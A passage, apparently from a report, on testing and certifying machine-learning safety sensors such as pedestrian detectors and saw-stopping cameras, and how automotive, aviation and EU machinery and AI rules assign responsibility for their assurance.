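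Tests of the whole system are also necessary, as an experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows. They retrained a published planner, first on recorded human driving and then by rewarding plans that scored well. Its score on recorded drives rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its collision rate in closed-loop tests rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The cause was that each plan began slightly too fast, and retraining increased this excess from 0.18 to 0.70 metres per second. The excess barely affects the score, which covers the whole planned path. But the car follows only about the first half-second of each plan before making a new one, so it repeats the excess every time. The closed-loop tests consisted of 90 short events, half of which the team chose because the original planner had failed in them on recorded data. The collision rates therefore don't apply to ordinary driving, but the comparison between the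 two versions is still a reason not to approve an update on its score alone.

Reusing the same test for every version makes it more likely that an inadequate detector will pass. A test at 95% confidence has a 5% chance of passing a detector that falls just short of the requirement. If a supplier tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The supplier should therefore select a version using one set of images and test it on another set that was not used in the selection.

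Bloomfield and colleagues' work for Dstl includes a template for managing changes. Its top claim is that the system will remain safe. The subclaims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation has suitable procedures for making changes. Before retraining, the developers analyse which requirements and hazards the change could affect and whether the guards need additional protections. Afterwards they repeat earlier tests, and someone with authority approves the updated case.

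The template expects these tests to show that the new version has "the same level of performance" as the old one. This standard is too weak on its own, since the detector in the example improved overall while getting worse at dusk. A better standard would set a separate limit for each hazardous situation.

Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend introducing an update on a few vehicles first, because its full effect is hard to predict. Several versions will then share the road, so developers have to consider how they interact. But if the old version has a critical flaw, keeping it in service during months of testing may be more dangerous than releasing an update with less evidence behind it.

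A sensor that keeps learning while in use makes the problem much harder because there is no fixed version to test. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the British nuclear regulator, explains that developers would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which it considers infeasible in most cases.

### Who must show what

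Standards and laws divide the responsibility in different ways:

| Rules | Who has to show what | Value of a separate approval for the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 (automated vehicles) | The vehicle's developer argues that the whole vehicle or driving system is safe | Can serve as evidence in the vehicle's case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | The developer of the AI part argues that it meets its safety requirements | Can serve as evidence in the vehicle's case |
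| UN rules on automated driving | The carmaker convinces an approval authority | No separate approval for a detector |
| Aviation rules | The equipment maker meets a minimum standard, and the aircraft's developer justifies the installation | Counts, but doesn't permit installation |
| EU Machinery Regulation and AI Act | The maker of a safety component convinces an independent body, and the machine maker assesses the machine | Can avoid a second independent assessment of the sensor |

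The ISO and UL documents are standards, which companies follow voluntarily or because a customer requires it. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 both require an assurance argument, while the two EU laws don't mention one. A company that sells an ML sensor for industrial machines in the EU could therefore meet its legal duties with technical documentation, a quality management system and test results, without writing down why these make the machine safe. Locherer and colleagues want companies to add the argument because it would let an assessor examine a claim and its evidence without retesting the complete system.

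In road transport, the UN rules allow separate approvals for simpler parts. A headlamp can have its own approval, which counts when an authority approves the car. Its required brightness and beam shape are much the same on any car, and a laboratory can measure them. A pedestrian detector has no comparable standard. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, applies to the vehicle, and the carmaker has to demonstrate that the whole function is safe. The early-2026 draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems also puts this duty on the manufacturer, which must provide a safety case and submit its safety management to an audit. The carmaker can include a supplier's case in its documents but is still responsible for it.

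Aviation has long separated approval of equipment from approval of its installation. A supplier can obtain an authorisation showing that, say, a radar altimeter meets a minimum standard, but an airline can't fit it to an aircraft on that basis alone. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, opened a consultation on draft AI rules in November 2025. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for ML in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. It treats a trained model and the software around it as a "constituent" of a larger system. The system's safety assessment determines what the constituent must achieve. This is close to the contract approach, with the system's requirements coming first.

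The EU's machinery law goes furthest towards approving a sensor alone. Its Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. A "safety component" under the regulation is a part, which may consist only of software, that performs a safety function and that its maker sells separately. An ML camera that stops a saw when a hand comes too close would be an example. If a safety component uses ML and has "self-evolving behaviour", its maker must involve a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has authorised to assess products. The maker can choose among three routes:

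- the body examines a sample of the product, and the maker ensures that later units match it;
- the body assesses the maker's quality management system;
- the body examines each individual unit.

The first route suits a mass-produced camera, but a retrained model may no longer match the sample. The maker then has to tell the body about any change that could affect whether the product conforms to the rules.

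The AI Act of 2024 builds on this procedure. An AI safety component counts as high-risk if the product law requires an independent assessment. The maker must then manage risks throughout the product's life, monitor it after sale and keep its documentation up to date. The notified body can ask for access to the training data and the model, which a machine maker who buys the camera may never see. These duties start later than those in the Machinery Regulation, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them further.

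It isn't clear which products these rules cover. Locherer and colleagues explain that "self-evolving" could mean any model that learned its behaviour in training, or only one that keeps learning after sale. Nearly every ML camera would need an independent assessment under the first reading, but very few would under the second.

Assessment is also difficult. Traditional tests may use a standard object, such as a black cylinder, to check whether a sensor detects obstacles. A supplier could train a model to recognise that cylinder perfectly, and passing the test would then be little evidence of how well the sensor detects people. Locherer and colleagues suggest that assessors could prepare representative test data and keep it secret from suppliers. They also warn that there may be too few notified bodies able to assess AI, and that the EU lacks the harmonised standards that makers would normally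 use to show that their products comply with the law.

Even if the camera is certified, the machine maker has to check that the blade will stop in time. Suppose the camera detects a hand within 0.1 seconds, the blade takes 0.4 seconds to stop and the hand moves at 2 metres per second. The camera then has to detect the hand at least 1 metre from the blade. If the machine maker fits a heavier blade that takes 0.9 seconds to stop, the distance doubles to 2 metres. The saw may no longer be safe, even though the camera's certificate is still valid.

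### Can a sensor be certified on its own?

The main argument for separate certification is economic. Graydon and Bate note that producing and checking safety evidence costs far more than writing the software. If ten carmakers buy the same detector, having each repeat the supplier's label checks and all 3,000 encounters would be wasteful. A certificate could also protect the supplier's secrets, because an assessor could examine the training data on behalf of all customers. Warden and colleagues' sealed sensor with a datasheet depends on a similar idea, since its buyers never look inside.

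The objection to certifying a sensor by itself is that its safety depends on the system that uses it. Graydon and Bate describe "hazard" as "irreducibly a system-level concept", and the same sensor behaviour may be dangerous in one system and harmless in another. Adelard likewise advises the nuclear regulator to consider the whole system before analysing the hazards of the AI component. An assessment that starts with the sensor will cover the failures that the supplier thought of, which may not be the ones that matter in a particular plant or vehicle.

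Both sides can accept a certificate that the sensor meets a guarantee under stated assumptions, but they disagree about how much an integrator may conclude from it. For the saw, the integrator can perhaps conclude quite a lot, because the hazard is nearly the same on every saw, the camera covers a small area with controlled lighting, and stopping the blade is almost always safe. The machine maker mainly has to check the mounting and the stopping time.

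The certificate is much less useful for a car. The list of assumptions is long and probably incomplete, stopping can be dangerous, and the effect of a missed pedestrian depends on the tracker, planner and brakes. A carmaker that buys a certified detector can avoid much of the work on data and basic performance, but it still needs its own hazard analysis, tests with the camera in its final position and closed-loop tests of the complete car. It has to repeat at least both sets of tests whenever the supplier retrains the model.
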